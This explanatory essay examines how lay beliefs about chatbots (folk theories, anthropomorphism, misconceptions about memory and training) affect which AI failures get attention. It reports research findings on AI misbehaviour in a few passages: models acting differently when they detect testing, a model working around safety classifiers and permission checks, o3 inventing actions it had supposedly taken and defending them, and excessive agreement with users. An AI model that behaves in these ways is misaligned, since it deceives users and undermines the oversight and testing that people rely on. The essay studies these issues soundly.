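# How non-expert beliefs about language models affect which AI failures get priority

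## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are products that companies build around such models. Almost a billion people used general-purpose AI systems of this kind at the start of 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Most of those people are non-experts, meaning they have no technical knowledge of how language models are built. So are most of the journalists who report on chatbots, the lawmakers who regulate them and the workers paid to rate their replies. They all still need some explanation of what a chatbot is and why it goes wrong, and they act on the one they have. The question is how much those explanations affect which AI failures get priority, and in particular whether they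 shift effort from risks that are harder to see or understand to errors that anyone can see.

In 2023 two lawyers gave a Manhattan federal court a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, penalised them for it. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) calls the fake citation the best-known of AI's legal mistakes. It is also easy to confirm, because looking up the case shows that it doesn't exist.

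A model that behaves well during safety tests and differently afterwards can look fine in any one conversation. To find the problem, somebody would have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, over many runs, without leaving clues in the prompts about which runs were tests. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the expert assessment, reports in one sentence that "hallucinations" (fluent but false output) have become less common, while some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

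### How developers make a chatbot

Developers start with an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, which they filter and split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the model takes in a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the standard objective as minimising next-token cross-entropy. At each position, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then reduces the penalty by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

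The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The penalty measures fit to the training text, so truth matters only as far as that text is true. A base model can easily produce a citation with plausible parties, a volume and a page number for a case that never existed.

A second stage turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's replies, and training makes the kind of reply they preferred more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers found through outside platforms and lists "preference selection" first among their tasks. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward correctness directly.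 Human opinion therefore matters most for replies that no program can check, including most advice and conversation.

Lin argues that this second stage, fine-tuning and RLHF, changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so it does not just add a layer of polite behavior to a neutral model.

GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A company typically adds standing instructions that the user does not see, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as search. "Memory" can mean three things in such a product. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data and do not change during a chat. The context, which is the current conversation plus anything the software has added, works as short-term memory and has a size limit. Separate stores, such as user profiles and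 logs, sit outside the model, and the software copies parts of them into the context when needed.

The user sees very little of this. One reply is a single sample from a distribution of possible replies, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The user also can't tell which layer caused a given behaviour. In the official app of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, political refusals come partly from the weights and partly from filters on the server, and both look the same to the user. The layer matters for repair because a company can change a filter or an instruction without retraining the model. Anthropic found, for instance, that the safety instructions in its chat product improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. Changing the weights requires more training, which may also change other behaviour.

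### Mental models, folk theories and anthropomorphism

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to predict what the system will do. Norman (1983) gave the idea much of its present form in the study of technology. He wrote that such models "need not be technically accurate (and usually are not)", but they have to be functional. His best examples come from watching people use pocket calculators. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, and some explained that a press sometimes fails to register. This explanation was often wrong, but pressing clear repeatedly worked on every calculator they owned and saved them from having to remember how each one behaved.

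Norman also distinguished the user's mental model from the researcher's description of it. Nearly all the evidence on chatbots comes from surveys and interviews, which provide only the description.

People can be wrong about how an algorithm works internally and still predict its behaviour well. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed 1,250 participants social media feeds ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. Participants did well when the algorithm tracked a single concept that they recognised and applied in the same way, even if the algorithm used a large language model. When any of those conditions failed, accuracy fell to near chance, even for an algorithm as simple as a word count. The experiment tested feeds rather than chatbots, but it suggests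 that when a non-expert's mental model of a chatbot is flawed, the problem is more a mismatch of concepts than a lack of engineering knowledge.

A folk theory is an informal explanation of a technology that people share and use to guide action. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) counted four in research on human-computer interaction alone. All four treat folk theories as informal knowledge, but they differ on points such as whether a folk theory has to give causes, and one attributes folk theories to "non-professionals". Lin disagrees with that attribution, arguing that "folk" describes the kind of explanation and that a researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a technical one. Lin's view seems better suited to this subject, because company leaders and safety researchers also repeat slogans. A folk theory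 may also be partly right. For example, "It's just autocomplete" describes pretraining fairly well but leaves out everything after it.

The two terms overlap, since a person can build a mental model out of a folk theory. But a mental model belongs to one person and serves a particular task, while a folk theory spreads among people and often covers things that a model of the machine would not include, such as the company's real motives. Researchers tend to measure mental models with prediction tasks that have right answers. They tend to collect folk theories through interviews or public posts, where, as Popowski and colleagues note, whether the theory is correct is usually not the main concern. So a study of folk theories can show what people believe about chatbots without showing how well those beliefs predict anything.

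Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as intention, feeling or understanding to something that is not human. According to the standard psychological account, *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), people do this more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind, when they want to explain and understand the thing's behaviour, and when they want company. Chatbots plausibly encourage anthropomorphism in all three ways, because they converse, behave unpredictably and are always available.

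In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish anthropomorphism, which observers do, from anthropomorphic design, which companies do when they give a product a name or a voice, or have it write "I". They also distinguish anthropomorphism from mind perception, the broader process of attributing mental capacities to things. Psychologists often divide those capacities into agency (planning, self-control) and experience (pain, pleasure), and a person can attribute agency to a chatbot without attributing experience to it.

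Anthropomorphism can be part of an explanation of how a chatbot works, but it is not an explanation by itself. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a citation to a court case that does not exist. If the person trusted the page number because they assumed the software looks cases up, that assumption was their mental model. If they later repeat a friend's view that chatbots lie when they don't know the answer, they are passing on a folk theory, and the word "lie" is the anthropomorphic part of it. The view that a chatbot is a faulty search engine is also a folk theory, but it attributes nothing human to the chatbot.

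These differences change how people interpret a failure. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes work by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how users react to nonsensical replies. Users with a computing background or long experience of language models treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices saw it as the model acting on its own, found it uncanny and developed a general fear of AI.

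### Visible failures and legible risks

A failure mode is a recurring way that an AI system, or the people who build or use it, cause harm or a risk of harm. The visibility of a failure is easy to confuse with the legibility of a risk. A failure is visible if an ordinary user can observe it in the system's output. A risk is legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, whether or not anyone has seen it happen. This use of "legible" follows Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety who argues that solving legible problems can speed up the release of systems whose less legible problems remain.

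| | Legible to decision-makers | Less legible to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible to ordinary users** | A made-up citation in a court filing | Excessive agreement with the user, which can pass for politeness |
| **Not visible to ordinary users** | Help with making a biological weapon | A model that behaves well only when someone is testing it |

Castel could deal with the made-up citations without a theory of language models. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'", he wrote. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles a database of such cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The database held more than 2,000 court decisions by November 2026. Some failures in legal work are harder to see than others. Hicks describes a range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. Opposing counsel might notice a weak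 argument at once, but a person without a lawyer might never notice it, and people representing themselves account for most of the decisions in the database.

Almost nobody has seen a chatbot help make a biological weapon, but the risk can be explained in one sentence, and companies have acted on it without waiting for a case. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, and it kept its biological safeguards on the generally released version. These decisions are early evidence against the simple claim that only visible failures attract effort.

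The evidence of excessive agreement is on the user's screen, but no single reply need contain a false statement, and the harm may come from a pattern that builds up over weeks. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, found that some participants saw flattering or authoritative replies as attempts to persuade them, while others interpreted them differently. These interpretations also influenced whether participants blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

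The model that behaves well only under test is hard to grasp for a different reason. A policymaker has to accept that a good test result may be weak evidence of safety, even though regulators and companies would otherwise rely mainly on such results. A failure can also go unnoticed because it is rare. Anthropic found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored internally. If that rate held for ordinary use, someone who read a thousand outputs would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing even one case.

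The table is a simplification, because both properties are matters of degree and a failure's place in the table can change. A less legible risk may become legible within weeks if there is a memorable incident or someone gives the risk a good name.

### The chain from belief to action

In the proposed chain, non-experts' beliefs about chatbots affect how they judge errors, and those judgements affect which failures become news. News coverage involves framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and suggest a particular cause, culprit or remedy. News reports also supply most of the entries in incident databases, the public collections of reported harms and near harms from AI. Coverage and databases then influence agenda-setting, the process by which some issues and not others get the attention of the public or of policymakers. Shorter routes bypass journalists and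 lawmakers, since raters' preferences go directly into training and companies respond to complaints about their products.

Each link could fail while the others hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Beliefs to judgement of errors | An experiment that changes what people believe about a chatbot, shows everyone the same error and finds different judgements |
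| Judgement to news | A comparison of the failures that reporters cover with a list from another source, such as test results or company logs |
| News to incident records | A count of entries that rest on press reports, and a search for known harms that have no entry |
| News and records to law | Hearings, dates and bill texts that trace a provision to an incident, set against similar issues that got little coverage |
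| Ratings to training | Models that share a base but learn from different people's preferences, with a measured difference in behaviour |
| Public incidents to company decisions | Records of staff, computing power and money before and after an incident, set against a risk that the incident did not touch |

Evidence of the last kind is the hardest to get, because companies rarely publish it. Outsiders mostly know only that a failure got attention and somebody then acted, which doesn't show that the attention caused the action. Hallucinations, for example, have become less common since the Manhattan case made them famous. Public embarrassment may have driven the improvement, but customers pay for accurate answers, so companies had reason to reduce hallucinations anyway. The action could also cause the attention, as when a company announces a fix and the announcement makes the news. Or a third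 factor, such as the release of a much more capable model, could increase failures, coverage and safety work at once. Showing that attention caused a fix requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

Displacement occurs when attention to one kind of risk reduces the safety effort spent on another below what it would otherwise have been. Safety effort means the staff, computing power, money and research time that go into preventing AI failures. Suppose a company's safety budget doubles from 100 to 200 after a scandal, while the part for less legible risks rises from 40 to 50. The share for those risks falls from 40% to 25%, even though spending on them grows. This is displacement only if that spending would have risen above 50 without the scandal.

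## What non-experts think a chatbot is

People who have never heard of tokens or pretraining still have some idea of what a chatbot is. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus-group discussions among laypeople and found that participants formed their ideas by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", reasoning backwards from what chatbots did when they used them, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. These folk theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what a user can expect of it. They also affected how people used chatbots.

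The term "machine learning" suggests software that learns from every conversation, but a model's weights don't change during a chat. Everyday verbs can also obscure what people believe about chatbots. CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*. Interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how a chatbot processes information, so they used words for what humans do, such as "thinking" and "reading". Someone who says a chatbot thinks may be stating a belief about the machine or just using the nearest available verb. Interviews alone can't easily separate the two, so drawings, chat logs and experiments are also useful.

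### Who is behind the chatbot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States to use two chatbots to book a hotel in New York, stop just before submitting the request, and draw a diagram of where their information had gone. One chatbot was Google's Gemini, which searched through Google Hotels. The other was ChatGPT with a plugin from the travel company Expedia.

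The drawings of Gemini showed four mental models. Four participants drew the chatbot as a key player that collected their details and passed them to Google, and their trust in Google did not extend to Gemini. Four saw it as a medium for reaching Google, which handled their requests. Another four treated Gemini as a representation of Google and judged the chatbot by their opinion of the company. The remaining nine drew an agent that carried requests straight to the booking service, without involving Google. For ChatGPT, all 21 drew an agent. Participants had noticed Expedia's logo and concluded that their data went there, whereas most overlooked the Google Hotels logo or took it for part of Google.

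Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues connect this gap to the simpler mental model of ChatGPT. The mental model seems to be only part of the explanation, because among the nine people who drew the agent model for both products, eight worried about Gemini and three about ChatGPT. The companies' reputations probably mattered too, as the researchers acknowledge.

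Several participants worked in IT, so the sample was not purely non-experts, and the task concerned data rather than how a chatbot writes its replies. Still, the drawings show that a person's theory of a chatbot can be about how its parent company makes money. One participant, who assumed that Google stored her data to sell her things, explained, "If you're not paying, you're the product." Someone who believes this is more likely to look out for misuse of data than someone whose picture leaves out the parent company.

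### What users assume when they type

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python for signs of what users assumed a chatbot could do. The conversations, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024, come from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with a free chatbot. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, handled only text, and could not browse the web, run code or recall earlier sessions. A prompt that relied on an ability the chatbot lacked was therefore evidence of a possible misconception. Language models flagged candidates, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They found at least one of eight such assumptions in 450 conversations. The four most common are listed below.

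| What the prompt assumed the chatbot could do | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Share of users who repeated the assumption in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a web page | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| Calculate like a calculator | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| Run code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| Produce an image, plot or sound | 62 | 63% | 0% |

The other four were rare. In eight conversations, the user assumed the chatbot remembered an earlier session, in seven that it could access the user's own computer, and in six that it knew about the latest software versions. In five, the user typed something like "clear" as if it were a command.

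The chatbot's reply often confirmed the user's mistaken belief about what it could do. One user supplied a link to documentation and got back "key points" that described a different method from the one on the page. Another asked for a reminder to phone somebody in two days, and the chatbot answered that it had set one. Users in this position get no sign that their belief is wrong, whereas a user who asks for a picture can see that none has appeared.

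This could explain why nobody in the sample repeated a request for images, while 18% of those who asked the chatbot to read a web page did so again in a later conversation. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who saw an obvious failure may instead have stopped using the chatbot. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, an analysis of 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates, provides some support for this second explanation. It found that replies in which ChatGPT declined a task at the outset reduced continued use at least as much as outright errors did. If that holds more widely, an honest refusal may both correct a user's mental model and drive the user away.

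The 450 conversations are a minimum, and they don't show how common these beliefs are among users in general. Some people may have been testing the chatbot, and WildChat probably attracted many users from the technology industry. Many chatbots can now search the web, run code and store information between sessions, so someone who wrongly expected those abilities in 2023 may be right today without having learned anything. Products with similar chat windows still differ in what they can do, so a correct mental model of one is hard to apply to another.

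### Six misconceptions and what is true in them

Lin sorts popular explanations of language models into six misconceptions, each of which starts from something true. Some dismiss the models and others humanize them.

| Belief | What is true in it | What it confuses | Practical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's just autocomplete", or a "stochastic parrot" | Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token | The training objective and the finished product | Dismissing what the product can do, especially with tools |
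| "It's the average of the internet" | Pretraining favours patterns that are common in text | The full range of possible replies and the one on the screen | Treating bland output as inevitable when it is often a product choice |
| "It just memorises its training data" | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Information in the weights, in the current conversation and in outside storage | Treating all output as copied, and missing the particular cases where copying is a real risk |
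| "It remembers everything about me", or "It remembers nothing" | The weights stay fixed during use, but a product may store information elsewhere | The same three kinds of memory | Trusting a chatbot to have learned from a chat, or designing a product as if it kept nothing |
| "Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core" | Separate filters do exist, and a company can remove some of them without retraining | Filters outside the model and changes to its weights | Assuming that safety training is free and reversible, and ignoring the values and trade-offs it brings |
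| "It thinks like a human", or "It understands nothing" | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Competence at a task and agency | Crediting the model with beliefs and rights, or denying abilities it has |

"Just autocomplete" is probably the most instructive of these because it leaves out tools. A model's predicted text can include a command to a search engine or another program. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then predicts what comes next. By repeating this many times, a model can control a long series of actions through next-token prediction. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without these tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Someone who judged GeneGPT only by how its model was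 trained would have badly underestimated it.

Lin argues that people who see models as mere parrots will understate the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse, while people who see them as proto-persons will divert the debate towards moral standing and "AI rights", which Lin considers premature. The judgement that this debate is premature depends partly on Lin's view that current models lack consciousness and human-like understanding, which some philosophers would dispute.

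The publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both warn authors that a language model may reproduce substantial text from existing sources. Lin thinks these warnings reflect the memorisation folk theory and give too little attention to more common problems, such as paraphrasing someone's ideas or copying the structure of an argument without credit. The warnings seem to focus on the more visible failure, since copied sentences are much easier to spot than borrowed ideas. However, publishers may focus on copied text because they can check for it, whatever they believe about how models work.

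Experts can hold folk theories too. "Stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 research paper, where it was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the sources of their data and the harms of synthetic text. "A blurry JPEG of the web" comes from the writer Ted Chiang, who compared language models to image compression. According to Lin, such phrases become folk theories when people, including researchers, detach them from the original argument and use them as complete descriptions. Experts also contribute to the view of chatbots as humanlike, since anthropomorphic language in computer-science papers has increased over the years and news reports amplify it.

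Lin's conceptual analysis explains how each belief on the list goes wrong, but it doesn't measure how many people hold each one. Researchers have measured that mainly for the humanizing beliefs, which psychologists had a theory about long before ChatGPT.

### How anthropomorphism works

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) treat anthropomorphism as ordinary reasoning about something unfamiliar. People reason about a puzzling object from what they already know, and their richest and most available knowledge is usually about humans, above all themselves. So they first assume the object is like a human. They may then correct that assumption using other knowledge, such as how that type of machine works, but this takes effort and they need to have the knowledge in the first place. This first factor in the account predicts that non-experts will anthropomorphise a chatbot more than experts do, other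 things being equal, because they know less that could correct the first assumption.

The second factor is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. Imagining a purpose behind strange behaviour makes it feel less random and suggests what may happen next, so people should be most inclined to explain a thing in human terms when it behaves unexpectedly. The third is the need for company, which makes lonely people more likely to look for human qualities in whatever is available.

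The prediction about unexpected behaviour matters most for AI failures, because failures are often unexpected. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested it in *Making sense by making sentient* (2010). They found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have its own beliefs and desires. In experiments, people also attributed more human qualities to a device when it was made to seem less predictable, so an error can make a machine seem more like a person.

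Chatbots add conversation, a trigger that earlier machines mostly lacked. The In-Mind article *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* points out that a chat window engages the mental habits people use to talk with one another, and that a few natural-sounding replies can be enough to engage them. In terms of the 2007 account, conversation brings knowledge about humans to mind before the user has any reason to think about machines.

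### What a five-minute video can change

If people reason from whatever knowledge is most available, what they hear about chatbots should change what they believe. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with US adults, excluding people with specialised knowledge of computing.

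The researchers made three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short explanation of how language models learn from data. Only the middle part differed. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video covered the tasks they are good for, and the companion video presented them as potential social partners with agency and intentions. The design follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished between explaining a thing's behaviour by its physical workings, by what it is for, and by what it believes and wants.

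The first experiment, in November 2024, had 470 participants in four roughly equal groups, one of which watched no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the others, and the difference came from two types of capacity.

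| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning or remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions or being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those five out. Participants drew conclusions beyond what they had heard. Some may also have guessed what the study was about and answered accordingly, which is hard to rule out in an experiment like this.

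Explaining the mechanism had little effect on how much of a mind people attributed to language models. Those who watched the machine or tool video gave about the same ratings as those who watched nothing, though they felt more able to get a model to do what they wanted. Watching any of the videos made participants more confident in their ratings. This is a little discouraging for public education, since a short explanation may leave people surer of what they already thought.

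The tool group trusted the models' output most, at 4.77, and the companion group trusted it least, at 4.31, so seeing more of a mind in the model did not mean trusting it more.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 604 new participants for the second experiment, which added a test of behaviour. For each of eight hard factual questions, participants read a response from a fictitious AI system called Theta and then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Separately, half of its explanations contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there.

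The companion video again raised attributions of mental capacities, replicating the original result, but the videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with the four groups ranging from 74% to 77%. Whether Theta's answer was correct made no clear difference either, presumably because the questions were too obscure for most people to know the answers. But participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when the explanation contradicted itself. The machine group agreed with inconsistent explanations only 57% of the time.

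A brief message can change what people believe about language models, with much less effect on what they do. The machine video may have made people a bit more alert to a visible flaw, but it didn't help them with an answer that was wrong but coherent, which is the harder case in practice. Participants also answered low-stakes questions minutes after a single video, so the experiments can't show what effect years of advertising, news and everyday use might have.

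### How many people see a mind in a chatbot

Estimates of how many people attribute consciousness to chatbots vary widely, mostly because of how researchers word the question. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 US adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience. About two thirds chose a rating above the lowest on the scale. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that only about one in five US adults in 2023 said that some AI system was already sentient. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, participants rated emotional capacities, including self-awareness, at an average of 1.75 out of 7.

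These results are compatible. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels something would count among the two thirds, would probably not say yes if asked directly, and would give ratings near the bottom of a seven-point scale. Overall, it is probably the case that many people don't rule out that a chatbot has a mind, a minority believe it does, and most think it knows and reasons but doesn't feel much.

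Familiarity does not clearly reduce these attributions. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more experience to it. This is a correlation, and people who find the software lifelike may use it more for that reason. But Chen and colleagues found that, among participants who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers gave lower cognitive ratings than those who had not. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half its explanations were incoherent, so the lower ratings may reflect the use of a bad chatbot more than chatbot use in general.

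Researchers can also measure how people see AI by collecting their metaphors for it, which doesn't require asking about consciousness. For *Metaphors of AI indicate that people increasingly perceive AI as warm and human-like* (2026), Cheng and colleagues collected around 12,000 metaphors from a nationally representative US sample over about a year. People compared AI to a tool, a genie and a thief, among other things. Over that period, the warmth and human-likeness implied by the metaphors each rose by a third or more.

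The trend in Chen and colleagues' experiments looks different. Between November 2024 and August 2025, average ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 on the ten items that both experiments included, while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed. The researchers suggest the fall may reflect people's growing familiarity with the technology. A change in how they screened participants between the two experiments could also account for some of it. Perceived warmth can rise while perceived intelligence falls, so the two trends don't directly contradict each other.

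### One false answer, four readings

One WildChat user gave a chatbot a link to an article and asked for a summary, and the reply confidently described an article on another subject. How a user interprets a reply like this depends on what they think a chatbot is.

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will conclude that it opened the wrong page, and will naturally send the link again or wish for a better search function. The WildChat user did roughly this, replying "what are you talking about?" and repeating the article's title. The diagnosis may be correct if the product has web access, but the chatbot in the WildChat conversation had never opened any page, so a clearer link would not have helped.

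Someone who thinks of a chatbot as ordinary software sees the same reply as a glitch, so they try again or wait for a fix. Chatbots do have glitches, such as the spell of gibberish from ChatGPT that Popular Science covered in *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)*. But a typical false answer involves no malfunction. The same process produces both true and false plausible sentences, so there is no single broken part for an engineer to fix.

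A third user says that the chatbot lied. People who know the technology well disagree about whether to encourage this reading. Willison (2023), a software developer, argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that warning the public matters more than choosing the most precise term, because everybody understands "lie" and the word puts people on their guard. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" as descriptions of false output. They prefer "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. On their view, a liar has to know the truth and want to hide it, and ChatGPT does neither. They also hold that its true statements come from the same indifference as its false ones.

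Willison's word is the better warning, but "indifference to the truth" better explains an invented citation. Neither fits every case well. O'Brien and colleagues quote a technical report which found that OpenAI's o3 model frequently made up actions it had supposedly taken for users, then defended the fabrications when users challenged it. "Indifference to the truth" seems a weak description of that behavior, even to someone who doubts that the model intended anything.

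People can call a chatbot's answer deceptive without blaming the chatbot. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about misleading information from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Participants held developers and hosting platforms responsible and, to a lesser extent, users. The types of deception they reported most often were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%). The researchers had chosen the categories and the word "deceptive", so participants might not have called an outdated answer deceptive unprompted. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, however, some participants blamed the model itself.

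The fourth reading is that the chatbot did it because it wanted to. Mild versions of this are common. Users who complained that GPT-4 had become "lazier" were using a word for a character flaw. OpenAI repeated the word in its response and added that the change "certainly isn't intentional", which addressed suspicions about both the model's motives and the company's own.

Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, observed a much stronger version of this. They had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 until it produced nonsensical replies, and then interviewed them. Novices took these replies for the model's own acts, while experienced users took them for errors. Participants' view of ChatGPT could also change abruptly, from something soothing and polite to either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity.

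The 2007 account would predict this. The behaviour was unexpected, which prompts people to look for an explanation, and novices knew too little about machines to correct one based on human behaviour. However, the study was small and used an old model and unusually strange replies. A false summary or an invented court case reads normally, so a novice who would be alarmed by gibberish may not notice it.

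Reading failures as errors usually serves experienced users well, since they can correct the output and carry on, but it can also lead users to overlook failures that are not random. For example, if a model acting on a user's behalf works around a permission check, the result may look like one more bug, and a user who has learned to ignore odd behaviour has little reason to report it.

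## How people judge a system from the errors they see

A user who has seen a chatbot fail usually wants to know what else it will get wrong. When a person fails, the answer depends a lot on how easy the task was. Someone who can't add two fractions probably can't solve a quadratic equation either. Failing to solve the equation is less informative, because plenty of people who can add fractions would fail at it too.

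Tasks that are easy for humans are not always easy for language models. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) note that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but failed to count the r's in "strawberry". It probably failed partly because models take in tokens rather than letters. Anyone who saw the strawberry error and judged ChatGPT as they would judge a person would have wrongly expected it to fail the course exam.

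### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can do some hard task, and then sees it fail an easy question. Let *a* be the share of able systems that fail the easy question and *u* the share of unable systems that fail it. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new estimate should be

P(able, given the failure) = 0.5*a* / (0.5*a* + 0.5*u*).

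Suppose the observer assumes that able systems fail the question 2% of the time and unable ones 30%, which might be about right for people. The failure is then 15 times as likely to come from an unable system, and the observer's estimate of the chance that the system is able drops from 50% to about 6%. But if the true rates are 15% and 20%, the failure is only 1.3 times as likely to come from an unable system, and the estimate should drop only to about 43%.

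The observer's arithmetic is fine in both cases. The mistake is in the rates, which come from experience with people.

### Maths problems and a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux call this mistake human projection and model it in two steps. First, people assume that the chance of success depends on a single level of ability and on how difficult the task is, so that failures on easy tasks are the strongest evidence of low ability. Second, they judge how difficult a task is for an AI partly by how difficult it is for humans:

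perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). The first step works well for exams taken by people. The second step causes problems whenever the two kinds of difficulty differ.

To test the model, the study used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of human test-takers who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its errors had almost no relation to how hard people found the problems, and it failed roughly a fifth of them at every level of difficulty.

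One group of 222 people predicted how a random person would do on various problems, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. The second group expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easy ones and underestimated it on the hard ones. Their predicted scores fell with difficulty about half as steeply as the first group's. This seems to be partly because people think machines are good at maths in general, since the scores predicted by the most optimistic tenth of the first group fell at nearly the same rate as those predicted for ChatGPT.

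Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their estimate for another, harder one. As the model predicts, a failure lowered their estimates more when the problem was easy than when it was hard. The regression implies a modest difference of about five percentage points, much smaller than the collapse in the worked example. Difficulty mattered about twice as much after a success, when solving a hard problem raised estimates more than solving an easy one.

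A field experiment with around 900 current or expecting parents gives stronger evidence about embarrassing errors. Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, sometimes answers the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real answers that parents had rated as equally useless, but in which one answer misread the question in a more understandable way. For instance, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Participants who saw the stranger errors lost 80% more confidence in Dewey's performance than those who saw the more reasonable ones. Of the first group, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the second. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so people were rejecting a good tool because of how its mistakes looked.

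Making a chatbot seem human may strengthen projection. In another experiment, participants repeatedly assigned maths problems either to humans or to an AI that did better than humans on hard problems and worse on easy ones. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had only about 60 people, so the exact gap is uncertain.

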